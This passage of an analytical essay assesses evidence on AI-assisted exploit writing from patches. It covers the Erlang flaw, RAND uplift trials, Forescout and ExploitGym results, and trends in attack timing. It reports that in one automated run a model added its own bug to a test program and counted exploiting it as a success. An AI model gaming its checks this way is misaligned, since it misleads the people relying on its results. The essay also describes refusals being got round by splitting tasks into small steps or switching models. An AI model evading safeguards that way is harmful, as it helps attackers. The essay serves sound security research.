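So a newer model with a simple prompt did better than an older one with a lot of help. But the models may have seen exploits for some of these flaws in training, and the flaw Tran and colleagues use as their worked example dates from 2018. Some of the fixes may also have included tests, since the team excluded only fixes that changed no source code.

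Tran and colleagues also found that 70.2 per cent of 26,803 CVE entries with fixes on GitHub had no test file in the fix. This weakens the reply that attackers can normally expect a hint like Erlang's regression test. But the typical fix was public 18 days before the CVE entry, whereas Erlang's release notes came out only a couple of hours before the announcement. Attackers who watch code repositories therefore often get a longer head start than Keeley had.

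The OCaml case suggests that some models now need very little information to write an exploit. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes Madhavapeddy saying that his own agents found the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, Claude Fable refused the task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro then wrote the exploit in under a minute from a vague description. One case seems too little to support Willison's conclusion that the slightest hint can be enough. Madhavapeddy already knew the answer, and someone who knows the answer can easily write a "vague" description that points to the right place. The flaw was also of a very familiar kind, in which an attacker can make a web server return files outside the folder it is supposed to serve.

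This evidence doesn't show whether GPT and Claude Sonnet 3.7 could have produced the exploit without the hints in April 2025. If the companies still offer those models, someone could test this by giving them the Erlang fix and removing the comment, the regression test and Horizon3's text one at a time, with no web access and perhaps 20 runs per version. A drop from 15 successful runs to two without the regression test would show that the sceptics were right about this case, while a drop to only 13 would greatly weaken Solar Designer's objection. Newer models may have been trained on exploits for this flaw, so they would have to be tested on a newly disclosed one.

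### The user's skill

In an early experiment, Wan and colleagues recruited 62 volunteers at Meta, half experts in offensive security and half technical staff from other fields. Each volunteer spent an hour on a hacking challenge with search engines only, then an hour on a similar challenge with Meta's Llama 3 405B model. The non-experts completed 22 per cent more stages with the model, and the experts completed 6 per cent fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant. Everyone worked without the model first, so some of the non-experts' gain could have come from practice.

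A better-designed study came two years later, a randomised trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of hacking tasks, half of them with AI and half without. The models included Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had repaired Keeley's exploit, and stronger ones such as GPT-5.

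Most of the measured uplift was not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, rather than helping equally at every stage.

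There may have been some uplift even though the result wasn't statistically significant. An even split of the 157 people across two skill levels and two conditions would put about 39 in each group. With around half of them finishing, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points, so a real effect of 18 points would be hard to detect. The trial also found that novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. That result wasn't statistically significant either, and it is harder to interpret because it leaves out everyone who gave up.

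Other comparisons of people are weaker evidence. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained from the agents while less skilled teams did worse, the opposite of the pattern in RAND's trial. But the teams were not randomly assigned, so those using agents may have differed in other ways. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares one novice, who used an AI hacking tool, with 29 participants in an earlier contest. None of these studies had people write an exploit from a fresh patch, so there is still no controlled measurement of the task Keeley did.

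Tests of models alone give some idea of what the human contributed. The security company Forescout tested more than 50 models between February and April 2025, when Keeley was also working. Its staff posed as an opportunistic attacker with some knowledge of the field. Of the models tested, 66 per cent failed the easier of two exploit-writing tasks and 93 per cent failed the harder one. Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved only the easier task. Even the models that succeeded needed a person to interpret errors and steer them away from dead ends. Both tasks involved memory corruption, which made them harder than the Erlang flaw in that respect, but the results suggest that an expert's corrections mattered a great deal at the time.

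Forescout repeated the tests in 2026 with eight models working as agents, without a person correcting them. Four solved the easier task, and two of those, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, also solved the harder one. GPT-5.3-Codex refused both. Compared with 2025, success rose from 7 to 25 per cent on the harder task and from 34 to 50 per cent on the easier one. These comparisons are rough, because the 2025 group contained many weak models and the 2026 group was mostly picked from strong ones. The figures "93 per cent failed" and "half succeeded" are not comparable, because the first is for the harder task and the second is for the easier one.

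In RAND's own follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. People in the trial had eight hours. The researchers used plain prompts containing no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. They conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same.

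That is probably right for those challenges, though the users were researchers, and a novice might not notice a stuck process or know what to do about it. The challenges also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. Still, this evidence makes the trial's weak results a poor guide to what novices can do now. The AI Security Institute's estimates also support this conclusion. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the length of cyber task a leading model could complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time human experts take, had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year.

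Researchers would have to run a randomised trial to settle the point about skill, giving a current agent to some beginners but not others and starting on the day a patch comes out. If most beginners with the agent produced working exploits and almost none without it did, Keeley's expertise would look much less important, at least for anyone using today's tools.

### How far the result generalises

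Keeley exploited one flaw, chosen because someone had called it easy. Two researchers, Weiss and Khayet, tried to automate the whole process for newly published flaws in open-source packages. They describe the result in *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?*, on the blog valmarelox. Their system reads the CVE entry and the patch, then writes an exploit and a small vulnerable program to test it on. Each flaw takes 10 to 15 minutes and costs about a dollar.

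The researchers had ten working exploits when they published, but they don't report how many flaws they had tried, so the success rate is unknown. In one run, the model added its own bug to the test program, exploited it, and counted that as a success. The researchers therefore also ran each exploit against the patched version and rejected any that still worked.

Exploiting a memory-corruption flaw is a harder test of generality, and Claude succeeded at one in March 2026. The FreeBSD project had published an advisory about a flaw in the kernel, or core, of its open-source operating system. The flaw let an attacker corrupt memory over a network. Three days later, the security firm Calif asked Claude for an exploit. Calif's *MAD Bugs* reports that Claude delivered one about eight hours later, after roughly four hours of work, and that the exploit took full control of the machine.

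Calif published all 44 of its prompts, so readers can check its account in a way they can't check Keeley's. Many of the prompts are short complaints or questions, and one is just "i want a shell." In others, the user gave Claude real direction, telling it to work in stages, correcting its choice of test machine, and at one point directing it to a different working exploit to see how that one gained access. The result is impressive, but Claude had some expert help and a relatively easy target, which lacked two common defences against memory corruption.

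The best evidence on a large number of flaws comes from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which covers 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, an agent received the source code, a description and an input that triggered the flaw, but not the patch. It had two hours to write an exploit that ran unauthorised code. The AI companies' safety filters were off. The team first tested the agents with the target software's standard defences off, then turned the defences on and repeated only the tasks that agents had solved.

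| Target | Tasks | Claude Mythos Preview, defences off | Defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | Defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

Mythos Preview solved about 17 per cent of the tasks with the defences off and about 5 per cent with them on. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in RAND's follow-up, solved 15 of the 898 tasks. Success on prepared challenges is evidently a poor predictor of success on real flaws of this kind.

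The counts are conservative in some ways. Each agent had one attempt, some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks when the team let it run past two hours. Wang and colleagues also didn't count exploits that used a different flaw from the one assigned, though these would still be useful to an attacker. Mythos Preview produced 69 of them and GPT-5.5 produced 90.

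When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 no longer made any progress towards an exploit. In 88.2 per cent of cases, the filters blocked it before it had used any tools. But the team used its ordinary prompts and didn't try to disguise the task. When Weiss and Khayet split the work into many small steps, commercial models stopped refusing, and Madhavapeddy got round Claude's refusal by switching to another model. Filters like these probably stop a careless beginner more reliably than a persistent one.

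The results suggest that Keeley's success was not a fluke for simple flaws in open-source software, but that it was weak evidence about what AI can do with memory-corruption flaws. ExploitGym has no targets from Windows, iOS or Android, so closed software remains the largest gap in the evidence. A convincing test would include every serious flaw disclosed in a future month, in both open-source and closed software. The agents would need to start before anyone had published an exploit, and the results would need to include their failures as well as their successes. Experts would also need to work on the same flaws by hand for comparison.

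### Effect on attacks

Attackers tried to exploit the Erlang flaw sooner than the most detailed account of the attacks, by Unit 42, suggests. Unit 42 saw its first attempt on 1 May 2025, about 13 days after Keeley's release. But TXOne Networks' *Observed Exploitation of CVE-2025-32433 in the Wild* (2025) lists 20 attempts on 18 April, in which attackers tried to install further software and erase their traces. Keeley's code was public by 02:30 UTC that day, so these attempts probably followed within a day of its release, though TXOne gives no times and they could have come just before it. TXOne recorded further waves in May and July, and on 9 June the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws known to have been exploited.

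Unit 42 counted 3,376 detections in early May, about 70 per cent of them from firewalls protecting industrial networks. Education accounted for 88 per cent of those industrial detections, and utilities, energy and mining for none, so the figures don't support the idea of a campaign against factories and power stations. Unit 42 warns that the sample was small. Some of the probes also looked more like testing than theft, because they only made the target look up an internet address belonging to watchTowr, a security company.

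Neither company links any of these attempts to AI. If Keeley's AI tools helped the attackers at all, they probably did so by making a public exploit available sooner. Comparing the attempts that TXOne and Unit 42 captured with the exploits circulating at the time might show whether attackers used Keeley's code, but it wouldn't show how long they would have waited without it.

A case from May 2026 provides better evidence of criminals using AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers found a criminal group with an exploit for a flaw in a popular open-source administration tool. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. Google had high confidence that the group had used AI, and called it the first confirmed case. The group planned to use the exploit on a mass scale,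 but mistakes in how it was built probably hindered that plan. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) adds that Google did not think its Gemini model was involved and could not identify which model was.

HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* describes this as a logic flaw, in which the program trusted something it should have checked. That makes it more like the Erlang flaw than the memory-corruption flaws in ExploitGym. The case goes further than Keeley's in one respect, because the flaw was a zero-day and the group had no patch to work from. But it is just as uncertain whether the group could have developed the exploit without AI.

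Attackers in general now exploit flaws much sooner than they did in 2018, according to estimates by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant measures the average time from a flaw's patch to its first exploitation. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the 2018 average as 63 days. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) gives the latest figure as minus seven days, meaning exploitation began on average a week before the patch.

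The average delay between patch and exploitation can be negative only if some flaws are exploited as zero-days, before their patches exist. Reading patches faster can't reduce the delay below zero. Suppose attackers exploit three flaws 3, 5 and 6 days after their patches, and a fourth 42 days before its patch. The average is minus seven days, although anyone working from patches still needed at least three. AI may be helping attackers find zero-days, but the Erlang case is supposed to support a different claim, that AI helps them turn patches into exploits faster.

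Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* uses another measure, the time until a flaw enters CISA's list. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 to 28.5, while the number of newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. Rapid7 attributes the acceleration to automation, AI and the trade in stolen access, without separating their effects. A flaw can also be listed long after the first attack. The Erlang flaw would count as 54 days on this measure, though TXOne recorded attempts two days after disclosure.

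These figures are hard to reconcile with Lbath and colleagues' finding of no noticeable change, but the three sources measure different things. A fairer test would exclude zero-days, track only flaws with a public fix, and compare the delay before the first attack before and after capable agents became available. If the delay shortened much more for open-source software, where a model can read the fix directly, than for closed software, AI would be a likely cause. Attributing particular attacks to AI would require direct evidence, such as logs from the attackers' machines or from the companies that run the models.
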